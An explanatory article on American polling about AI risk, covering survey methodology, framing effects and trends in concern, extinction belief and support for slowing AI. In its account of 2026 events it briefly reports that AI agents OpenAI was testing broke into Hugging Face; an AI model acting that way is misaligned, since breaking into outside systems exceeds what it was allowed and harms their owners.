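# Public opinion on AI risk and the choice between caution and progress

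## Polls, framing and the debate over slowing AI

Public opinion on AI risk includes what people believe about the harm AI could do and what they want governments and companies to do about it. The harms range from lost jobs and hacking to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most evidence about these opinions comes from surveys, most of them American. The surveys show fairly clearly that a majority of American adults think AI is developing too fast, with 64 percent saying so in the poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). What people want done about the speed is much harder to determine, because support varies with the proposal and how the pollster words it.

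Three proposals recur. A slowdown lowers the pace of development, a pause halts some of it for a time or until developers meet a condition, and a ban prohibits it with no set end. Some proposals cover all AI, others only the most capable ("frontier") systems, and others only superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A person can therefore consistently support both a ban on superintelligence and more AI in hospitals.

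### From answers to a percentage

Pollsters cannot question all of the roughly 270 million American adults, so they usually ask one or two thousand and treat their answers as an estimate. This estimate, given as a percentage for each question before any breakdown by group, is called the topline. Its quality depends first on how the pollster recruited the sample.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, picks household addresses at random and invites residents to join its AmeriSpeak panel. For its joint poll with the Associated Press, which Labow reports, NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026. Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel in much the same way. ABC News and the Washington Post used that panel for their October 2026 poll, reported in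 The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, usually for a small payment. Polling one is cheaper and faster than recruiting a random sample. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found respondents for its April 2023 poll on Prolific, an online opt-in panel. YouGov, the firm behind several of the best-known AI polls, also relies on volunteers.

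Neither sort of sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If, for example, 65 percent of adults have no college degree but only 50 percent of respondents lack one, each respondent without a degree counts as 65/50, or 1.3 people, and each graduate as 35/50, or 0.7. If 60 percent of respondents without degrees and 40 percent of graduates want AI slowed, the raw figure is 50 percent and the weighted figure is 53 percent. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate version called multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model estimates the answer for each combination of traits, and the pollster averages those estimates, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

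Weighting can correct a poll only for traits the pollster has measured, which is a real worry for polls on AI. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. Experience of programming or computer science predicted support for developing AI that was 0.30 standard deviations higher, a larger difference than sex, party or a college degree predicted. People who join online panels are probably more at ease with computers than other people. If so, an opt-in poll weighted only by age, sex and education would still somewhat overstate support for AI, and the weighting would not reveal the error.

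Then there is chance. The standard formula for the margin of error, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. Suppose that 1,000 people drawn at random answer a question and half say yes. The square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, so the margin is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster drew a fresh sample again and again, about 95 in every 100 of the ranges built this way would contain the true figure for the population.

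The margin of error is larger for subgroups. If 400 of the 1,000 respondents are Democrats, the margin for Democrats is 4.9 points. A change between two separate polls of 1,000 people has to exceed about 4.4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Weighting also widens the margin, since a few heavily weighted respondents can shift the result. That is probably why AP-NORC published a margin of 2.9 points for its 2,140 respondents, when the plain formula gives 2.1. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have the same 2.9-point margin.

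The margin of error reflects only chance in who is sampled, not the effects of question wording, question order, answer options or who volunteers. For an opt-in panel the formula has no strict justification, because nobody knows what chance any given person had of joining. The effects it leaves out can be much larger than the margin. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, and three months later Rethink Priorities found 48 percent. With 805 and 2,444 respondents, chance could account for about four points of that gap. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities had offered more gradations of good and harm to choose from. Rethink Priorities' researchers said they could not tell what had caused the difference.

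### Framing, agreement and unsettled opinions

Psychologists and political scientists had studied such effects for decades before anyone polled on AI. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 22 percent chose the certain option. Presenting the same information in different words is called equivalence framing.

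An AI question in an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, shows how the same opinion can be framed in two ways. Some respondents would accept superhuman AI once it had been shown to be safe. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts them among those who say that it should not be developed until it is proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* says that they want it developed only after such confirmation. "Not until" and "only after" allow the same things, but the first sounds like a prohibition and the second like conditional permission. To learn whether the difference matters, a pollster would need a split sample, giving each wording to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

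Emphasis framing is looser and far more common in politics. Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient to promote a particular account of a problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. *Framing Theory* (2007), by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, gives an example in which 85 percent of respondents favoured letting a hate group hold a rally when the question opened with the importance of free speech, but 45 percent did when it opened with the risk of violence. Unlike the students in the disease problem, people whose answers change here need not be inconsistent. They may care about both free speech and safety, and the opening words determine which comes to mind.

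In 2023, YouGov asked Americans three versions of a question about pausing some AI development, and 58 to 61 percent supported a pause. Rethink Priorities reworded the question to say that "some" technology leaders had signed a letter in favour, where one YouGov version had said more than 1,000, and added other technology leaders' objections. Support was 51 percent. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral framing might explain the lower figure, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still drew 60 percent. The two organisations also used different panels. The change in emphasis may have shifted support by a few points, but a majority supported a pause in every version.

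A definition given before the first question can also emphasize some aspects of AI over others. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, gave their 2,519 respondents a paragraph explaining that some AI technologies can work without human supervision and "can replace humans for many tasks". The same paragraph mentioned music recommendations and medical research. Most people need an explanation of this kind, but no explanation is neutral. Still, many changes in wording don't affect the answers. The Center for the Governance of AI asked people whether they agreed that a technology needs careful management, and randomly varied whether the statement referred to "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". Any differences in the answers were small enough to be due to chance.

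Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The classic check is to compare responses to opposite statements. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 45 percent of respondents agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, but only 35 percent disagreed that it would make life worse. Likewise, 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse, but only 26 percent disagreed that it would make life better. If people treated the two statements as exact opposites, agreement with one would match disagreement with the other. Instead, agreement was about ten points higher in both cases, as it would be if some respondents tended to say yes to either statement. This does not prove acquiescence, since a person may expect AI to improve life in some ways and damage it in others. The survey's statements about harmful and valuable unintended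 outcomes are even weaker evidence, because both can easily be true.

Respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, so many pollsters avoid agree-or-disagree questions and use a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the positions on offer. This removes that bias but also hides anyone who holds both positions or neither.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied people with no settled opinion, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. So many people changed sides, in both directions, that Converse could reproduce the pattern by assuming that a small group held firm views and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions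 rather than a lack of opinions. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever is most prominent in their minds at the time, which would explain both why their answers change between interviews and why framing affects them.

Rethink Priorities warned that poll questions on a subject as new and complicated as AI may produce "pseudo-opinions". When the Center for the Governance of AI asked people to rate American or Chinese AI research against the rest of the world, 23 percent of those asked about American research and 26 percent of those asked about Chinese research chose "I don't know". Without that option, many of them would presumably have given a rating anyway. The center also asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they destroy. Some respondents were given a horizon of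 10, 20 or 50 years and others none, and their answers did not detectably differ. People may expect the same balance throughout, but it seems at least as likely that many reported a general feeling about AI and jobs. The public has heard more about AI since this research was done in 2018 and 2023, so the share with no view has probably fallen. But most respondents still first consider a specific policy, such as a conditional halt to frontier training, when a pollster brings it up.

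### Who asks, and what they want

Academic researchers want findings that will survive review. The Center for the Governance of AI publicly registered its analysis plan, which makes it harder to search for a flattering comparison afterwards, and named its funder, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Eom and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also list their funders and print the full distribution of answers. This approach delays publication. They collected their data in October 2025 and published in June 2026, a month before an event that may have changed some of the answers.

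Rethink Priorities is independent of the AI companies, but it cares about the outcome, since it offered its poll as a guide for policymaking and for advocacy on AI risk. To its credit, it published results that such advocates would be unlikely to choose, including the finding that most Americans worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives.

News organisations want results while the subject is fresh. AP-NORC, for example, published its results ten days after its last interview. Media polls like this often have the best samples, but they cover many subjects at once and seldom have space to word the same AI question in several ways.

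Campaign groups want poll results they can quote. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours slowing AI, had YouGov survey 1,001 people in 2023, and Vox reported the result as what American voters want. The Future of Life Institute released its 2025 poll in the same week as a public statement against superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark reached that figure by counting everyone except the 5 percent who backed fast, unregulated development as an opponent of a race. Groups on the other side have the reverse incentive. One is Leading the Future, a political committee that fights state AI laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund it in 2025. A sponsor's interest is a reason to read the question, and whatever respondents saw before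 it, before looking at the percentage. It does not make the figure false, and campaign groups often hire the same polling firms as universities do.

### The events behind the questions

Pollsters mostly ask about whatever is in the news, so the date of a poll matters. The first wave of questions on slowing AI followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No major laboratory paused. The letter expressly excluded a pause on AI development in general, a limit that a one-sentence survey question can easily leave out.

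On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that now carries a later date. Bloomberg's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Because the prohibition could be lifted once the two conditions were met, it is closer to a pause of unknown length, and a poll that calls it a ban is asking about a different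 policy.

The debate over slowing AI changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his position that the country needs only a smart president. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield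 to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China.

Trump then signed a voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but does not slow AI development. AP-NORC had finished its interviews the day before, so its respondents had heard the calls to slow down and Trump's refusal, but could not have been reacting to the accord. ABC News and its partners published in October, after the signing.

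In early October Trump announced a government task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By mid-October the force had told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Trump's position on regulation had not softened by November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

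On 3 December 2026, US administration officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord to set dates for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control. Proposals outside the White House went much further that week. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently and a seven-figure campaign by a new group, Irreplaceable, to halt all frontier development. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have not yet agreed on a bill of their own.

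## How worried people are about AI

Some polls find that large majorities of Americans are concerned about AI, while others find that few give it much thought. Campaigners for limits on AI can cite the former and their opponents the latter, but both findings may well be right, because the polls measure different things. A person can express concern when a pollster brings AI up and then not think about it again for a month. She can regard human extinction as possible but very unlikely. She can also expect AI to do more good than harm and still be concerned about the harm. Headlines tend to describe all of these attitudes as "worry", which makes public opinion look more contradictory than it is.

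### Concern when asked

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, it surveyed 3,488 adults from its randomly recruited panel, and 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

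Pew's question shows which feeling is stronger but not how strong either one is. A person who is slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is very worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures the two feelings separately. In a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI (38 percent "very" and 42 percent "somewhat") and 35 percent were excited, so at least 15 percent were both.

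Six months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 80 percent in March came from a question about AI in general, so the two figures don't show a fall in concern. People who said they were concerned did not necessarily expect such a threat. Rethink Priorities pointed out that answers to a 2023 YouGov question, about concern that AI might end the human race, could reflect how probable respondents thought it was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. Quinnipiac's question has the same ambiguity.

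### Worry in daily life

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot or more.

The organisation has since repeated the question in Pulse, a large recurring survey of American adults. The second wave surveyed about 5,600 people from February to April 2025. Rethink Priorities reported that 19 percent did not worry at all, 37 percent worried "only a little bit" and 29 percent worried "a fair amount", which leaves about 15 percent who worried more. Most still worried little or not at all, but their share had fallen from 72 to 56 percent in two years.

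Most of that change came early. Rethink Priorities measured it with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey reports more worry than a randomly chosen person from another, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The value for 2025 was 0.59 compared with April 2023, a modest rise, and 0.51 compared with the first Pulse wave, from July to September 2024. The researchers suspected that worry was levelling off and planned to check with a third wave. They also expected that a major AI incident could raise it again. These interviews took place well before the incidents of summer 2026.

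In the 2023 data, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry. Expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people was linked least. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity. It also suggested that the question about harm in general correlated best with worry because it covers every kind of complaint about AI.

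Even job loss feels rather distant to many people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The figure is higher when the question also covers lost hours. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41 percent of employed people in a University of Pennsylvania survey that February and March were worried they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

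### The chance of catastrophe

In the same April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". YouGov had asked a similar question that month without a time limit. Seventeen percent said extinction by AI was very likely, and another 27 percent said it was somewhat likely, though some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future.

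People might also have hidden their opinions for fear of looking unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, because people usually speak more freely about what others believe. The average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent, both above the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. The true figure may therefore have been a little higher than 9 percent, although respondents may instead have overestimated how much others feared AI.

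When Rethink Priorities asked people which single cause was most likely to lead to human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI.

More recent figures look much higher. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters interviewed from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent of adults said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH reported.

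Without an identical question asked in both years, polls can't show whether belief in extinction has risen or fallen since 2023. Comparing 9 percent in 2023 with the later figures of 27 and 33 percent suggests that belief has tripled, but starting from YouGov's 44 percent in the same month of 2023 suggests that it has fallen. The pollsters used different time limits and different answer scales. Answers about "high risk" are particularly hard to interpret, since some people use the phrase for an outcome that is unlikely but terrible. The polls show only that a sizeable minority takes extinction seriously when asked.

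Extinction was also the least widely feared danger in the October poll. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll were likewise more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 percent), even after a summer of news about such agents.

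Jain's survey also shows that expecting extinction has little effect on voters' political priorities. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So about nine in ten of those who expected extinction put two other issues first. The figures imply that most of the voters who named AI did not expect extinction, and presumably chose it because they worried about jobs or some other harm. The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is still too strong, because a voter who cares a good deal about AI may reasonably use both choices on the cost of living and health care.

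### Benefit against harm

In most recent polls that ask whether AI does more good or more harm, more Americans choose harm than good, but the margins vary widely. The results depend heavily on whether respondents can answer that the two are equal. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on a yearly survey with Bentley University, includes that answer. So do Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a YouGov poll (2026). The polls from Quinnipiac and from ABC News and its partners do not.

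| Poll | What respondents judged | Harm or negative | Equal | Good or positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos), October 2026 | AI's effect on society | 57% | not offered | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | AI in their day-to-day lives | 53% | not offered | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
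| Gallup, 2026 | AI overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | AI's effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |

In Gallup's survey, people who think AI does more harm than good outnumber those who think the opposite by over four to one. In Quinnipiac's, the ratio is about 1.6 to one. The questions differ in other ways, but the gap is most likely because many people with mixed opinions choose "good" when they have to take a side. Strong opinions are more heavily negative. In the ABC poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society, and only 2 percent called it extremely good.

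People are also less negative about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Forty percent expected AI's impact on society to be negative and 16 percent positive, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). For their own lives, 31 percent expected a negative impact and 23 percent a positive one. In the ABC poll, a majority thought AI was bad for society, but 50 percent thought it was good for them personally and 49 percent thought it was bad. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, describes a similar pattern in 2025.

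Opinion varies even more depending on the area AI affects. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research and 16 percent expected it to do harm. In the summer survey, 6 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on personal privacy and 69 percent expected a negative effect.

### Why Pew and Ipsos disagreed

Two well-known polls from 2025 appear to contradict each other. Pew found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Ipsos found an almost even split, with 42 percent agreeing and 41 percent disagreeing that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" (Second Raven, *What Do People Really Think About AI*, which presents both results).

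The two surveys' questions differ in several ways that widen the gap between their results. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which suggests a chatbot or a navigation app, while Pew asked about the "increased use" of AI in daily life, which suggests a trend that may go too far. Ipsos also asked for a judgement, whereas Pew asked how people felt. A patient may judge that a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects and still feel more concerned than excited about taking it. Pew offered a middle answer, which 38 percent chose. Finally, Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a favourable statement, so the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states would have raised the favourable figure.

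An August 2025 poll helps show how much each difference matters. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, as Ipsos had, but it specified "for society" and offered a middle answer. Twenty-five percent saw more benefits and 36 percent saw more drawbacks, or about 1.4 negative answers for each positive one, compared with one in Ipsos's poll and five in Pew's. Asking about society and dropping the agree-or-disagree format seem to explain some of the gap between Ipsos and Pew, but more of it probably comes from asking about concern and excitement instead of benefits and drawbacks. This division is rough because the panels also differed.

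On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had in mind when they answered. Most had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time at work. In this group, 62 percent agreed with the statement and 10 percent disagreed. The other 36 percent of respondents had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Of these, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

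With about 320 people in one group and 180 in the other, the 31-point difference in agreement has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so it is not due to sampling chance. Its cause is less clear. Second Raven concludes that what respondents were thinking about "determined entirely" how they answered. But the interviewer didn't assign people to think about themselves or about society, and asked for their reasons only after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify the answer. A split sample, with one half asked about their own lives and the other half about society, would show whether this focus changes people's answers.

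The replication also failed to reproduce Ipsos's even split, as 50 percent of Second Raven's respondents agreed and 20 percent disagreed. The firm also has an interest in the result, because its article promotes its own interview method as the remedy for misleading polls. But the Pew and ABC polls, which had much larger samples and no such interest, also found people more positive about their own lives than about society. Second Raven is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, though the size remains doubtful.

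### Whether concern is growing

Pew's series is the longest one with identical wording. It gives the following shares of adults who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
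| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT came into wide use, and the overall figure has hardly moved since. But in Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

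These results are compatible. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025, and who decided a year later that AI does more harm than good, would change her answer to Gallup but not to Pew. Some of Quinnipiac's rise may also come from people who previously had no opinion, since the share with no opinion fell seven points over those eleven months, while the share expecting more good fell only four.

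*Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to about four in ten. Overall, though, the repeated questions suggest that Americans judged AI's effects more harshly in early 2026 than a year before, while the balance between their concern and excitement stayed about the same.

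Annenberg has the most careful evidence on change within 2026, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. In February and March, 42 percent expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 39 percent between 16 June and 19 July. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have changed. The survey did detect a larger shift over the same months, when opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

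It is harder to say whether the summer's incidents made people more worried. Pew finished its interviews in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Annenberg finished on 19 July, too early to record much reaction. Gallup's interviews must also have been too early, since its results were public by 29 July, when Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* appeared.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. If the September poll had about the same margin of error as the March one, 3.3 points, the true change lies between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. A large rise in pessimism on this question is therefore very unlikely.

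But an attack by AI agents on a software company has little to do with most people's daily lives, so it might have changed what they think about AI escaping control without changing their opinion of the chatbot they use at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September that asked how serious AI's risks are, presents the change very differently from Quinnipiac, but both could be correct. A better test would be to ask the same question about extinction or loss of control, in the same words, in spring and autumn. The 27 percent in Jain's survey and the 33 percent in the ABC poll can't be compared this way, because one survey covered registered voters and the other all adults, and the questions differed.

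### Young and old

Polls from 2026 seem to conflict on which age group is more worried. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. But when AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development in September, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

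The two polls asked different questions, but that does not resolve the conflict, because Pew asked nearly the same question as the AI Policy Institute in the same month and got a different answer. The institute asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks, and found a gap of 32 points between its youngest and oldest groups. Pew found a gap of four points, with 55 percent of under-30s and 59 percent of those 65 and over more concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll also showed little difference, with 78 percent of Generation Z and 82 percent of baby boomers very or somewhat concerned.

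Chance explains some of the difference. The youngest group in the institute's poll had only 215 respondents, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). The margin of error for that group is 6.6 points before accounting for weighting, and about nine if weighting widened it as much as it did for the whole sample. Pew's 55 percent falls outside even the wider margin.

The choice of respondents probably matters more. The institute surveyed likely voters from opt-in web panels, while Pew surveyed adults in general from a randomly recruited panel. Twenty-six percent of the institute's youngest group were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 percent of Pew's under-30s, which is consistent with opt-in panels attracting people who like technology. The institute's youngest group also included people in their early thirties, but that can't explain much of the gap, because Pew's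 30-to-49 group was almost as concerned as its under-30s.

The institute's pattern resembles Pew's 2024 survey, in which 39 percent of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI, 20 points fewer than among people aged 65 and over. Since then, the figure has risen by 16 points among the young and has not changed among the oldest. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Because two separate series with consistent wording agree, young people do seem to have turned against AI, and the claim that older people are much more worried is probably out of date.

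Young people are now more pessimistic than older people when asked about AI's effects rather than their own feelings about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. In the October ABC poll, 65 percent of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. In March, 81 percent of Generation Z told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of the Silent Generation, born before 1946. But people in mid-career were the most worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49 feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 29 percent of those under 30.

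The polls conflict only on which age group is more likely to think AI is moving too fast. Contrary to AP-NORC, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI use is moving too fast, in a poll that RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to January 2026. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Yet in December 2025, Fox News had found voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and over to support a slower pace. Young people's opinions may have changed between January and September, as they did in the Pew and Gallup series, but the two Fox polls gave opposite results only a month apart.

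Young people may have stronger feelings about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that they were more likely than older people both to believe that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. If so, how relaxed or alarmed they seem will depend on whether a question brings to mind the gains or the threat to jobs.

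### Gender, experience and nationality

The difference between men and women is much more consistent. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 87 percent of women and 73 percent of men were concerned about AI, and 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned. The AI Policy Institute found that 65 percent of women and 47 percent of men were more concerned than excited. Rethink Priorities also found more worry among women in 2025. Both opt-in and random samples show the gap, so it is unlikely to come from how pollsters recruit respondents.

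Women worry more about AI than men do, but not because they expect it to become more powerful. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, women were more negative than men about AI's overall effects and more sceptical that it would ever become more intelligent than people.

People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected a negative impact and 29 percent a positive one. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may stay away from it. But people who feel they know more about AI are more worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. So greater familiarity with AI will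 not necessarily make the public calmer. The share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent in the year before that poll, while the public's opinion of AI's effects got worse.

Faverio and Kikuchi report that Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. Small gaps between countries may be due to translation, since "concerned" and "excited" have no exact equivalents in some languages. But a poll of Americans is still a poor guide to how worried people are elsewhere, and campaigners overclaim when they cite one as proof of what "the public" or "humanity" fears.

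## Support for slowing, pausing and banning AI

Worry about AI does not reliably predict what people want done about it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may oppose every law that would slow it, because they distrust the government or expect China to carry on regardless. People who find the pace about right may still want a ban on superintelligence. Pollsters therefore need to distinguish the view that AI is developing too fast from support for regulating it, slowing it down, pausing some of it or banning some of it. Journalists and campaigners often treat support for one of these measures as support for another.

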